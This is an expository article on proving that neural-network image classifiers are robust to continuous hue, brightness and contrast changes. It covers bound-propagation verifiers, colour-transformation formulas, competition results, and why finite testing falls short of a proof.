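# Formal verification of neural networks under continuous changes of hue, brightness and contrast

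## What is being proved, and the tools the proof uses

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network gives an acceptable answer on every input in a specified set. An image classifier assigns a photograph to a class such as "frog" or "stop sign", and one useful set for it consists of all the versions of a single photograph that a change of hue, brightness or contrast can produce. Cameras and weather cause such changes constantly, and a classifier can misclassify a slightly brighter copy of a photograph it gets right. The amount of brightening is a real number, so the set has uncountably many members, and a proof has to cover them all together because nobody can run the classifier on each one.

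### Images, scores and the margin

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. This gives 3,072 numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier passes the list through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

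The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network's answer is correct and stable wherever the margin is positive. With ten classes, the margin is the smallest of nine differences between the correct class's score and another class's, so a proof has to show that all nine are positive.

A made-up classifier with two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Its image is (0.4, 0.6), and its margin is

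margin = 0.85 − x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.6).

Suppose we brighten the image by adding the same offset b to both pixels, with b from 0 to 0.4. Substituting x1 = 0.4 + b and x2 = 0.6 + b gives a margin of 0.25 − b + 2·ReLU(b − 0.2). The margin starts at 0.25, falls to 0.05 at b = 0.2, where the ReLU switches on, and rises back to 0.25 at b = 0.4. Its lowest value is positive, so the answer is stable over the whole range. This takes a minute by hand with one neuron, but it is difficult with ten thousand.

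In general, write g(x, t) for the image that results from transforming x with strength t. The number t (or the few numbers, if brightness and contrast change together) is the parameter, and the images g(x, t), as t runs over its allowed range I, form the image family of x. The property to prove is

min over t in I of margin(g(x, t)) > 0.

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) state the property in this form and then seek the largest δ for which it holds for every parameter of size up to δ. In practice, a verifier returns a certified range, which is the largest range for which it has proved stability, and the true range may be larger.

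The property concerns one image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) calls it local safety and distinguishes it from global safety, which requires the property to hold for every possible input and is far harder to establish. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover another photograph of the same sign.

### Many moving pixels, one degree of freedom

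Most work on neural network verification instead lets every pixel change independently by up to a small amount ε and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same. The usual values of ε are tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 benchmarks with values that include 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Proofs are difficult even at these values. For networks trained to make them easier, the best share of test images both classified correctly and proved stable was about 66% at 2/255 and about 35% at 8/255.

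A modest lighting change is large by this standard. A brightness offset of 0.1 changes all 3,072 numbers by 0.1, more than three times 8/255. But because every number changes by the same amount, the brightened images lie along a single straight line in a space of 3,072 dimensions until some pixel reaches its limit of 0 or 1.

One can always enclose that line in a pixel box, the set in which every pixel varies independently within its own interval, and give the box to an ordinary verifier. A proof for the box also holds for the family, since the box contains the family. But often no such proof exists. In the two-pixel example, the box lets x1 range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 from 0.6 to 1. One corner is the image (0.4, 1), where the margin is 0.85 − 1 + 0 = −0.15. No brightness offset produces that image, since it would have to brighten x2 by the full 0.4 and leave x1 unchanged. But the image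 is in the box, so the claim is false for the box, and even a better verifier couldn't prove it.

The same thing happens on real networks. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested whether the steering output of a self-driving network with over 10,000 ReLUs stayed within 30 degrees of the original on ten random road images. When all pixels shifted together by up to 10 (evidently on the 0-to-255 scale), they proved the property for all ten images. When each pixel could change independently by up to 10, they found a violation for all ten. When the independent changes were limited to 1, they could not prove the property for half the images, because the program ran out of time before finding either a proof or a violation. Ten images are a small sample, but a ten-to-none split is unlikely to be chance.

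### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the margin is positive on a whole set of inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, describes the task as proving that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. If F is the margin as a function of the parameter, the box is just an interval of brightness offsets, or a rectangle of brightness and contrast values.

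A verifier is sound if it never declares a set safe when the set contains a failure. It is complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The fast methods in the next part of this section are sound but incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that such methods either confirm the property or leave the outcome unknown. An "unknown" is not evidence that a failure exists, because the bounds may just have been too loose.

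Complete verification takes a lot of computation. Finding the smallest change that flips a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, noted that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a single example on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Today's complete verifiers do better by using branch and bound. They try the whole range with a fast incomplete method, split it if the proof fails, and repeat on the parts.

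A complete verifier can still run out of time before it reaches an answer. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposer of one 2026 competition benchmark, while preparing it, ran a leading complete verifier on 60,000 questions about independent pixel changes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier left 2,994 questions, about 5%, unanswered.

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

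Both kinds of verifier need a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over a set. The best current tools get it from linear bound propagation, which encloses each neuron between two linear functions, layer by layer. Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs are difficult to bound.

Take one neuron whose input z is known to lie between l and u. If l is zero or more, ReLU(z) is just z. If u is zero or less, ReLU(z) is 0. Either way the neuron acts as a linear function on the whole set, and the method makes no error there. The trouble comes when l is negative and u is positive, because the graph of ReLU then has a bend inside the interval. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) gives the standard enclosure:

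- an upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the bent graph;
- a lower line, αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The lower line is safe because αz is at most zero for negative z and at most z for positive z. The upper line is furthest from the true graph at the bend, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Wang and colleagues derive the same expression for the largest error of their closely related relaxation. The gap shrinks as the interval [l, u] narrows, which is why splitting the parameter range tightens a proof.

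In the two-pixel example the neuron's input is z = x1 − 0.6 = b − 0.2, which runs from l = −0.2 to u = 0.2. The upper line is 0.5z + 0.1, and its largest gap is 0.1. The ReLU enters the margin with the positive weight 2, so a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line. Replacing ReLU(z) by αz gives

margin ≥ 0.25 − b + 2α(b − 0.2).

The right-hand side is linear in b, so its minimum over the range is at one of the two endpoints, and finding it takes almost no computation. The remaining step is to choose α.

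| α | Lower bound on the margin | Its minimum for b from 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 − b | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | b − 0.15 | −0.15 |

With α at either extreme, the bound is negative, so the verifier has to report "unknown" even though the property is true. With α = 0.5, the verifier proves the property over the whole range at once, as it would with any α strictly between 0.375 and 0.625.

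The proof succeeds only because it keeps both pixels as functions of b. The second pixel contributes the term −b and the first contributes 2αb, and these cancel at α = 0.5. Over the pixel box, x1 and x2 are separate variables, so the terms cannot cancel and the best obtainable bound is −0.15.

In a deep network, this step has to be repeated many times. CROWN, the version by Zhang and colleagues, starts from the output and works backwards. It replaces the ReLUs of one layer at a time with lines and folds the result into new weights, until the bound depends only on the input. The sign of the accumulated weight at each neuron determines which line keeps the bound valid. For a lower bound on the margin, CROWN uses the lower line if the weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative.

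The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first compute these bounds for every neuron. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the recursion, which uses the bounds already established for the earlier layers to find l and u at the next one, replaces the ReLUs there with linear bounds, and substitutes back. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Their method also covers smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, because it needs only a pair of lines that enclose the function on an interval.

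Older methods fix each α by a rule. DeepPoly sets every slope to either 0 or 1, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out, and both choices fail in the two-pixel example. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a gradient-based search for better slopes, now known as α-CROWN. The program computes the bound, works out how it would change if each α moved a little, adjusts them all to tighten it, and repeats. Because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, the bound is sound no matter when the search stops.

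With the example's single neuron, the best slope recovers the true minimum of 0.05 exactly, but in a network with thousands of neurons, the best slopes usually leave a gap between the computed bound and the true minimum. Each neuron whose input can be either negative or positive adds some error, and later layers can magnify it. Verifiers close the gap by splitting the input range, or by treating a ReLU's negative and positive inputs as separate cases. *Beta-CROWN* showed how to include the ReLU cases in the bound computation itself, so that a graphics processor can handle thousands of subproblems in parallel.

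### From colour attacks to general verifiers

Interest in colour changes grew out of attacks on image classifiers. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by one amount and the saturation (colourfulness) by another, leaving each pixel's largest colour component unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image. The accuracy of the classifier VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first attempt, which changed only the hue, succeeded on more than 14% of the images.

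A network trained to withstand small independent pixel changes did little better against large colour shifts, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. The attack could shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel, turning a frog purple for example, which is a harsher test than a natural change in lighting. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, which still left about 31% of images misclassified.

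Attempts at proof had begun slightly earlier, in 2017, when Pei and colleagues checked brightness, contrast and ten other properties. Their method relied on stored pixel values being whole numbers, which means that a range of parameters yields only finitely many distinct images. In 2018 Wang and colleagues checked the driving network, using bounds on the network itself. Both studies covered brightness and contrast, which, unlike hue, act linearly on pixel values.

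Semantify-NN, a system by Mohapatra and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. It handles hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation in one scheme by writing each transformation as extra network layers in front of the classifier, so that existing verifiers can work directly on the transformation's parameter. The idea is still the natural starting point, but the verifiers they used date from 2018 and 2019, and others have long since overtaken them.

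The best guide to what has replaced them is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems and equal-cost hardware. In 2025, the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the optimised slopes described above with branch and bound. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, with 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, scored 2,278.6, ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6) and NeuralSAT (1,725.5).

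In the scoring, a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. These counts include claimed failures that came without a valid counterexample, so they are not all false proofs. They may also miss some false proofs, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, and a wrong "safe" is discovered only if another tool finds a failing input. Two of the benchmarks avoid this problem. One contains planted failures that are hard to find, and the other uses problems with known answers.

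Some tools in the table can also answer "safe" without proving it. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, bases its "safe" answers on sampled outputs, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which finished fifth, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who relies on a "safe" answer from such a tool needs to know which mode produced it.

The ranking also doesn't measure performance on colour. None of the properties described in the 2026 competition report varies hue, brightness or contrast. The closest benchmark is MetaRoom, which covers small camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even there, the organisers' files give the verifier a box of pixel values instead of the one-parameter family of images. The competition shows which programs are good at bounding a network over a box, but someone who wants a proof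 about brightness has to supply the transformation.

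## Writing down the transformation and its range

Proving that a network is stable under brightness changes requires a formula for the change, and more than one is in use. Software libraries use the same name for different operations, so a network can be "stable for contrast changes up to 0.5" under one definition but not another. Mohapatra and colleagues published formulas for all the colour changes discussed here, which makes them a convenient reference for comparing the others.

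### Brightness and contrast

They give brightness and contrast one formula with two parameters:

g(x; b, c) = clip((1 + c)x + b, 0, 1).

Here x is any one of the numbers that make up the image. The brightness parameter b adds the same amount to every number, and the contrast parameter c multiplies every number by the same factor. The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, since an image can't store values outside that interval.

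Until the clip takes effect, the result is an affine function of b and c, meaning a constant plus fixed multiples of each. Varying b alone gives a straight line of brightened images, and varying c as well extends that line to a flat two-dimensional region.

The line bends where a pixel is clipped. The brightness range in the two-pixel example stops at 0.4 because the second pixel, which starts at 0.6, reaches 1 there. For b between 0.4 and 0.6 the image is (0.4 + b, 1), and beyond 0.6 it stops changing. In a photograph, pixels reach their limits at many different offsets, and each of these offsets adds a bend.

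Leaving out the clip can change the verification result. Take the two-pixel image at c = 0.7 and b = 0. Without the clip, the formula gives (0.68, 1.02) and a margin of −0.01, which is a failure on an impossible image, since pixel values cannot exceed 1. With the clip, the image is (0.68, 1) and the margin is +0.01.

The order of the two operations matters too. If the contrast change comes after the brightness change, the result before clipping is

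(1 + c)(x + b) = x + cx + b + cb,

and the last term multiplies one parameter by the other. If a single dial t sets both, the image is x + t(1 + x) + t², which is a curve. A verifier that works with weighted sums has to bound the product separately. Often one can avoid this by treating (1 + c)b as the offset. When c is at most 0.05 in size and b at most 0.1, the new offset is at most 0.105, so a proof for the original formula with offsets up to 0.105 covers the other order as well.

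That argument fails if the software clips after every step. Brightening the two-pixel image by 0.5 gives (0.9, 1). Darkening the result by 0.5 gives (0.4, 0.5), because clipping lost part of the second pixel's value. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, therefore define an image family by a fixed order of operations, each acting on the output of the previous one.

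*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids clipping. Its proof method requires that two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. To meet this requirement exactly for colour, it multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate powers of two, then divides the whole image by its largest value. But doubling all three channels and dividing by the new maximum gives back the original image, so these transformations include no overall change of brightness.

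### Hue, saturation and lightness

Hue is the position of a colour on the colour wheel. HSL, which stands for hue, saturation and lightness, is one of several ways to compute it from the red, green and blue values R, G and B. Let M be the largest of the three and m the smallest. Then

- the lightness is l = (M + m)/2,
- the colour range is d = M − m,
- the saturation is s = d/(1 − |2l − 1|).

Mohapatra and colleagues measure hue from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60 degrees. Red is at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3, blue at 4, magenta at 5, and red again at 6. When red is the largest component, the hue is (G − B)/d, plus 6 if that is negative. When green is largest, the hue is 2 + (B − R)/d, and when blue is largest, it is 4 + (R − G)/d.

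To shift the hue by t, we compute h′ = (h + t) mod 6, look up three numbers in the table below, multiply each by d and add m. In the table, V stands for 1 − |(h′ mod 2) − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 as h′ goes from an even number to the next odd one, then falls back to 0 at the next even number.

| New hue h′ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | V | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | V | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | V |
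| 3 to 4 | 0 | V | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | V | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | V |

The orange-brown pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), for example, has a largest component of 0.8 and a smallest of 0.2, so l = 0.5, d = 0.6 and s = 0.6. Its hue is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1/3. If the hue shifts by 2/3, the new hue is 1, the table gives (1, 1, 0), and the pixel becomes 0.6 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.2 = (0.8, 0.8, 0.2), a dull yellow. If it shifts by 1 instead, the new hue is 4/3, V is 2/3, the table gives (2/3, 1, 0), and the pixel becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), a yellowish green.

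As the shift increases from 0 to 2/3, only the green value changes, rising from 0.4 to 0.8. From 2/3 to 1, only the red value changes, falling from 0.8 to 0.6. The path through colour space is two straight segments that meet in a corner at yellow. A full turn of hue takes the pixel around six such segments and back to its starting point.

The corners matter because a straight line between points on either side of one contains colours that no hue shift can produce. For example, the midpoint of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) is (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), which has a lightness of 0.45, but hue shifts keep the lightness at 0.5. Shifting the first colour's hue by 0.5 gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) instead.

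Each coloured pixel's path has one corner per unit of hue shift, at a point that depends on the pixel's starting hue. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its path can have up to 1,024 corners per unit and 6,144 around the full colour wheel. The path is straight between corners, so a few ReLUs can reproduce it exactly.

Saturation and lightness have formulas of the same kind. To change the saturation by t, replace R by

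l + (R − l) · clip(s + t, 0, 1)/s,

and do the same for G and B. Raising the example pixel's saturation by 0.2 gives about (0.9, 0.37, 0.1). The path is straight until the saturation reaches 1, at t = 0.4, and stops there.

For lightness, let l′ = clip(l + t, 0, 1) and replace R by

l′ + (R − l) · (1 − |2l′ − 1|)/(1 − |2l − 1|).

Increasing the lightness by 0.2 turns the example pixel into (0.88, 0.64, 0.52). As l′ runs from 0 to 1, the pixel moves in a straight line from black to its most vivid version at l′ = 0.5, then changes direction and moves in a straight line to white.

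### One name, several operations

MMCV, a computer-vision library, defines a brightness change as a blend with a black image, which multiplies every pixel value by a factor. Mohapatra and colleagues call the same operation a contrast change.

PyTorch's image library uses another definition of contrast. It blends the image with the average of its greyscale version, so values above the average and values below it move in opposite directions. The choice of definition matters in the two-pixel example, where the average is 0.5. Raising the contrast by half about zero gives (0.6, 0.9), where the margin is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong. Raising it by half about the average gives (0.35, 0.65), where the margin is 0.2. Under this second definition the margin is 0.25 − 0.1c, which stays positive from c = 0 to c = 0.5, so the classifier's answer doesn't change over that range.

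Contrast about an average p is the original formula with b = −cp, because p + (1 + c)(x − p) = (1 + c)x − cp. A proof of stability for every contrast change up to 0.05 and every offset up to 0.03, in either direction, therefore also covers the same contrast changes about an average of 0.5, which need offsets of at most 0.025. With contrast defined about the average, brightness and contrast can be applied in either order with the same result, apart from clipping, because adding b to every pixel also raises the average by b.

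A description in words is not enough to identify the formula. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen classify brightness as linear and contrast as non-linear, although both are affine in the formula above. Any report of a certificate for "contrast" should therefore include the equation.

Definitions of saturation differ even more. HSV uses the largest component M (the "value") in place of HSL's lightness, and defines saturation as d/M. Removing all the colour from a pure blue pixel, (0, 0, 1), gives a medium grey of 0.5 in HSL but white in HSV. Kornia, another vision library, adjusts saturation by blending the image with its greyscale version. The usual greyscale weights give blue only about 11%, so the same pixel becomes nearly black.

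A hue shift produces the same colours in HSL and HSV, because both define hue in the same way and the shift leaves M and m unchanged in both. A certificate computed in HSL therefore also covers the shifts in PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, which works in HSV, once the units are converted. A full turn is 1 in PyTorch, so its limits of −0.5 and 0.5 are −3 and 3 on the scale used here.

R Documentation's *Adjust the hue of an image*, which describes the same operation for R, notes that both ends of that range give the complementary colours. The two ends give the same image because each is half a turn from the original. A program that stopped each hue at 0 or 6 instead of wrapping it around would produce the wrong colours. Shifting the orange-brown pixel by −2/3 takes its hue from 1/3 through 0 to 17/3, which gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.4). The colour changes continuously through red during this shift, even though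 the hue value jumps from 0 to 6. Stopping at 0 would give (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) for every shift below −1/3.

HSL's simple geometry makes its colour changes less realistic. Turning pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), into pure blue is a hue shift of 3 that keeps the HSL lightness at 0.5, but the blue looks far darker. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4*, a draft standard for colour on web pages, describes OkLCh, a newer colour space with better hue uniformity. The conversion from OkLCh uses the sine and cosine of the hue angle, so a hue shift follows a smooth curve. Some OkLCh colours also fall outside the range a screen can display, so software has to replace them. HSL shifts stay within the displayable range and consist only of straight segments, which makes them much easier to verify.

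### Pixels without a hue

A grey pixel has R = G = B, so d = 0 and the formula for hue divides zero by zero. This is harmless for a hue shift, which multiplies the table entries by d, so the pixel stays grey whatever hue the software assigns to it. W3C warns that in a related colour space the computed hue angle can swing wildly near grey. The same happens in HSL, but a hue shift cannot change any channel of a nearly grey pixel by more than d, which is tiny.

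Saturation is different because its formula divides by s, which is 0 for grey. If a program follows the common convention that grey has hue 0, raising the saturation of the grey pixel (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by 0.5 turns it into (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), a strong red. A program that leaves grey alone returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both choices are defensible as code, but they give the network different inputs, and a proof about one does not apply to the other.

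Nearly grey pixels are a problem under either convention. On the 0-to-255 scale, (128, 128, 129) is one step of blue away from grey. Raising its saturation by 0.5 gives about (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) on the 0-to-1 scale, which is clearly blue. A neighbouring pixel of (129, 128, 128) turns just as red. An additive saturation shift can therefore cover a grey road with coloured speckle from sensor noise. Kornia's blend avoids this because it multiplies the differences between channels, so small differences stay small.

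Black and white pixels have a corresponding problem with lightness, because the saturation formula divides by 1 − |2l − 1|, which is zero for both. In *`hsl` still has `powerless` hue and saturation*, romainmenke quotes a rule from a draft of the CSS standard that sets the saturation to 0% when the lightness is 0% or 100%. Under that rule, a black pixel passes through the greys as its lightness increases. But a pixel one step away from black, (0, 0, 1) on the 0-to-255 scale, has a saturation of exactly 1, so increasing its lightness by 0.5 turns it bright, saturated blue.

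Real lighting does not have this effect. If a dark photograph is misclassified under an HSL lightness shift, the cause may be amplified noise, so it helps to look at the failing image before drawing conclusions about the network. The brightness and contrast formula is a better way to model more or less light.

### How large a range to ask for

There is a way to tie that formula to physical light. Image files don't store light intensity directly. In sRGB, the usual encoding, W3C gives the intensity behind a stored value v as ((v + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, except for very dark pixels. Multiply the intensity by k, convert back, and the new stored value is

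k^(1/2.4) · (v + 0.055) − 0.055.

This has the form (1 + c)v + b, with 1 + c = k^(1/2.4) and b = 0.055c. Doubling the light gives c ≈ 0.33 and b ≈ 0.02, and takes the two-pixel image to about (0.55, 0.82), where the margin is only 0.03.

Camera makers add their own processing, so the correspondence is approximate, but it helps in judging published ranges. In their experiment varying brightness and contrast together, Mohapatra and colleagues limited c to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. The largest corresponds to about 12% more light, much less than the change when a cloud moves off the sun.

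Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen instead set the range for each image by running a grid search for the nearest failure, then had the verifier try to prove stability up to that point. This tests a verifier well, since the target is as hard as it can be. However, the range is not a safety requirement, because it depends on the network being tested, and a fragile network can score close to 100% by being given a small range.

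For one CIFAR-10 network, the nearest failure in hue was on average 3.36 units away, more than half the colour wheel, and their system verified the network over 99% of that distance on average. Their ranges extend from 0 in one direction only, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues bound the size of the shift in either direction, so a range of 1 runs from −1 to 1 and covers twice as many hues. Figures from the two papers must be adjusted for this difference before they are compared.

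Human judgment can also set the required range. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people to sort the results into ten classes. They used 25 images at each of four strengths, including zero, and average accuracy was above 93% at every strength. The panel was small and the patterns were not hue shifts, but the same procedure can be applied directly by showing viewers the transformed images and ending the range where they start to disagree about the label.

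Such a test would probably limit saturation to fairly small changes, because Hosseini and Poovendran observed that large ones make a picture either grey or too colourful to look natural. If two or more parameters vary, the test should include the corners of the range, because an image with the greatest allowed brightness and contrast may be unrecognisable even if each change is mild on its own.

### When colour carries the label

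Certifying a range of colour changes assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout. For traffic signs this is doubtful, because a hue shift of 2 units turns red into green and a shift of −2 turns it into blue. Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average hue shift of 2.31 units on one network that classifies German signs, and 2.41 on a version trained with hue-shifted images. They checked each image against one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier than checking all of them.

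On German roads, a red-bordered disc usually prohibits something and a blue disc usually gives an instruction. The shape and symbol are often enough to identify a sign, so ignoring hue might be correct for many signs, but it might also remove a cue that the network needs for others. The size of the certified range can't distinguish these cases. A network that used only each pixel's HSL lightness would pass a test over the entire hue wheel.

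*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) shows what can happen when the cue is lost. It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The researchers first attacked the SmolVLA model in simulation with a coloured spotlight, using an optimiser to choose the light's colour, intensity, height and beam angle. SmolVLA's success rates on three sets of tasks fell from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero.

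They then trained a second version on images with randomly altered colours, including hue shifts of up to 180 degrees either way. Under the same kind of attack, this version succeeded on 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of runs, close to its results in normal light. When they converted the camera images to greyscale, it did as well as before, while the original model's success rate dropped to between 0% and 10%. The retrained model had evidently stopped using colour, which the simulated tasks hardly ever required.

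They gave a real robot arm a task that did require colour, which was to pick up either a red ball or a blue one of the same shape, as instructed. They compared the two kinds of training with a third, which varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness just as widely but left the hue alone. Each version had 80 attempts in each kind of light.

| Training of SmolVLA | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight attack | Failures from a wrong-coloured ball, normal light |
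|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered colours | 78.8% | 21.3% | 2 of 80 attempts |
| All properties varied, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% | 37 of 80 attempts |
| Hue held fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0 of 80 attempts |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages that Watanabe and colleagues report. With hue-varied training, the arm succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, about what a coin toss would give. The 95% intervals for the first two success rates in normal light don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

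Holding the hue fixed didn't lower the success rate on a task where colour didn't matter. Under attack, the versions retrained with fixed and varied hue each succeeded in 67.5% of 40 attempts, while the original never succeeded. Fixing the hue helped in telling red objects from pink ones, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. On that task, in normal light, the fixed-hue version succeeded in 82.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 65.0% for the original and 50.0% for the varied-hue version.

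A second model, π0.5, gave weaker evidence. Its success rate on the red and blue balls in normal light was 47.5% with unaltered colours, 40.0% with varied hue and 51.3% with fixed hue, and these differences are within the margin of error. It already confused the colours before retraining, so varying the hue could do little further harm. The clear result comes from one model and one robot. The experiments involved training rather than proofs, but anyone who sets a hue range for a certificate faces the same choice.

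That range must be less than half the distance between the closest hues that the classifier has to tell apart. Suppose two objects differ only in hue, one red at 0 and the other blue at 4, each on a grey background. They are 2 units apart the short way round the hue wheel. Shifting the red one by −1 and the blue one by +1 makes both magenta, so the two images become identical and any classifier must give them the same answer. No classifier can therefore tell the original objects apart and also be stable under all shifts of up to 1 unit in both directions, or over any larger range.

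In practice, the hue range should be much smaller, since cameras and lamps rarely turn red into anything near magenta. The robotics software that Watanabe and colleagues used shifts hue by at most 18 degrees (0.3 units) by default, a range that keeps red and blue far apart.

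## Why testing finitely many settings is not a proof, and when a finite computation is

After choosing a formula and a range, one can first run the classifier at many settings and look for a wrong answer. A single wrong answer disproves stability, but it is less clear what many right answers establish.

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that testing finitely many settings of a real-valued parameter proves nothing about the settings in between. They imagine an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced rotation angles from 0° to 90°. Neighbouring angles are 0.00009° apart, and a classifier that is right at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong somewhere between them. A finer grid narrows these gaps but does not remove them. Moving a picture by whole pixels, or covering part of it with a square patch, allows only finitely many settings, so testing all of them is a proof. For those changes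 they ran the classifier on every case, which took between 0.14 and 1.36 seconds on average, depending on the network.

Test results alone cannot prove that a network is stable across a continuous range of settings. A finite computation can prove this if it also uses a fact about the image or the network that rules out a change of prediction between the tested settings. The fact may be that pixel values are whole numbers, that the margin cannot change faster than a known rate, or that a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

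### A failure that six tests miss

The two-pixel image (0.4, 0.6) is brightened by b, which ranges from 0 to 0.4. Lowering the constant in the classifier's margin from 0.85 to 0.79 produces a faulty variant whose margin is 0.19 − b + 2·ReLU(b − 0.2). A tester might try six evenly spaced values of b on both versions.

| Offset b | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
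| Margin, original | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Margin, faulty variant | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Every margin in the table is positive, but the faulty variant is wrong for every b between 0.19 and 0.21. Its lowest margin is −0.01, at b = 0.2. The failing interval is a quarter as wide as the spacing of the tests and falls between two of them. Five evenly spaced tests would have included b = 0.2 and found the failure, so adding a test can make a grid miss a failure it would otherwise have found.

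Random tests avoid this kind of bad luck. The failing interval takes up 5% of the range, so if 59 offsets are chosen at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one lands in it. If all 59 passed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the range fails. That may be good enough for some purposes, but a proof has to show that none of the range fails.

The attack bound is the smallest parameter value at which a search finds a wrong answer, and no certified range can exceed it. With the five-test grid, the attack bound for the faulty variant is 0.2, slightly above 0.19, where the failures begin. Mohapatra and colleagues use grid searches to find this upper limit and compare their proved ranges with it.

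### When pixel values are whole numbers

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the software rounds its results to whole numbers, a tiny change in the parameter usually leaves the image unchanged. On this scale the two-pixel image is (102, 153), and the brightness range runs from 0 to 102 steps. The range therefore contains only 103 different images, and testing all of them is a proof for a classifier that receives rounded values. The faulty variant fails this test at offsets of 49 to 53 steps.

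Pei and colleagues built VeriVis on this idea. The program computes a list of critical parameter values, chosen so that any setting between two neighbours on the list produces the same image as one of the two. It then runs the classifier once for each value. For brightness, the list is the whole numbers from −255 to 255. For contrast, which multiplies every stored value by a factor, the list is the fractions m/n, with m and n from 0 to 255, because these are the factors that turn a stored value n into a whole number m. There are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 of these fractions, however large the picture is.

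Rounding can even make the number of different rotations finite. If the software moves each pixel to the nearest whole-number position, a 224 × 224 picture has at most 95,496 different rotations between −2° and 2°. The million-angle grid has only about 44,000 angles in a range that wide, so it could miss more than half of these rotations. Mohapatra and colleagues blend neighbouring pixels instead and don't round the result, and their argument holds for that kind of rotation.

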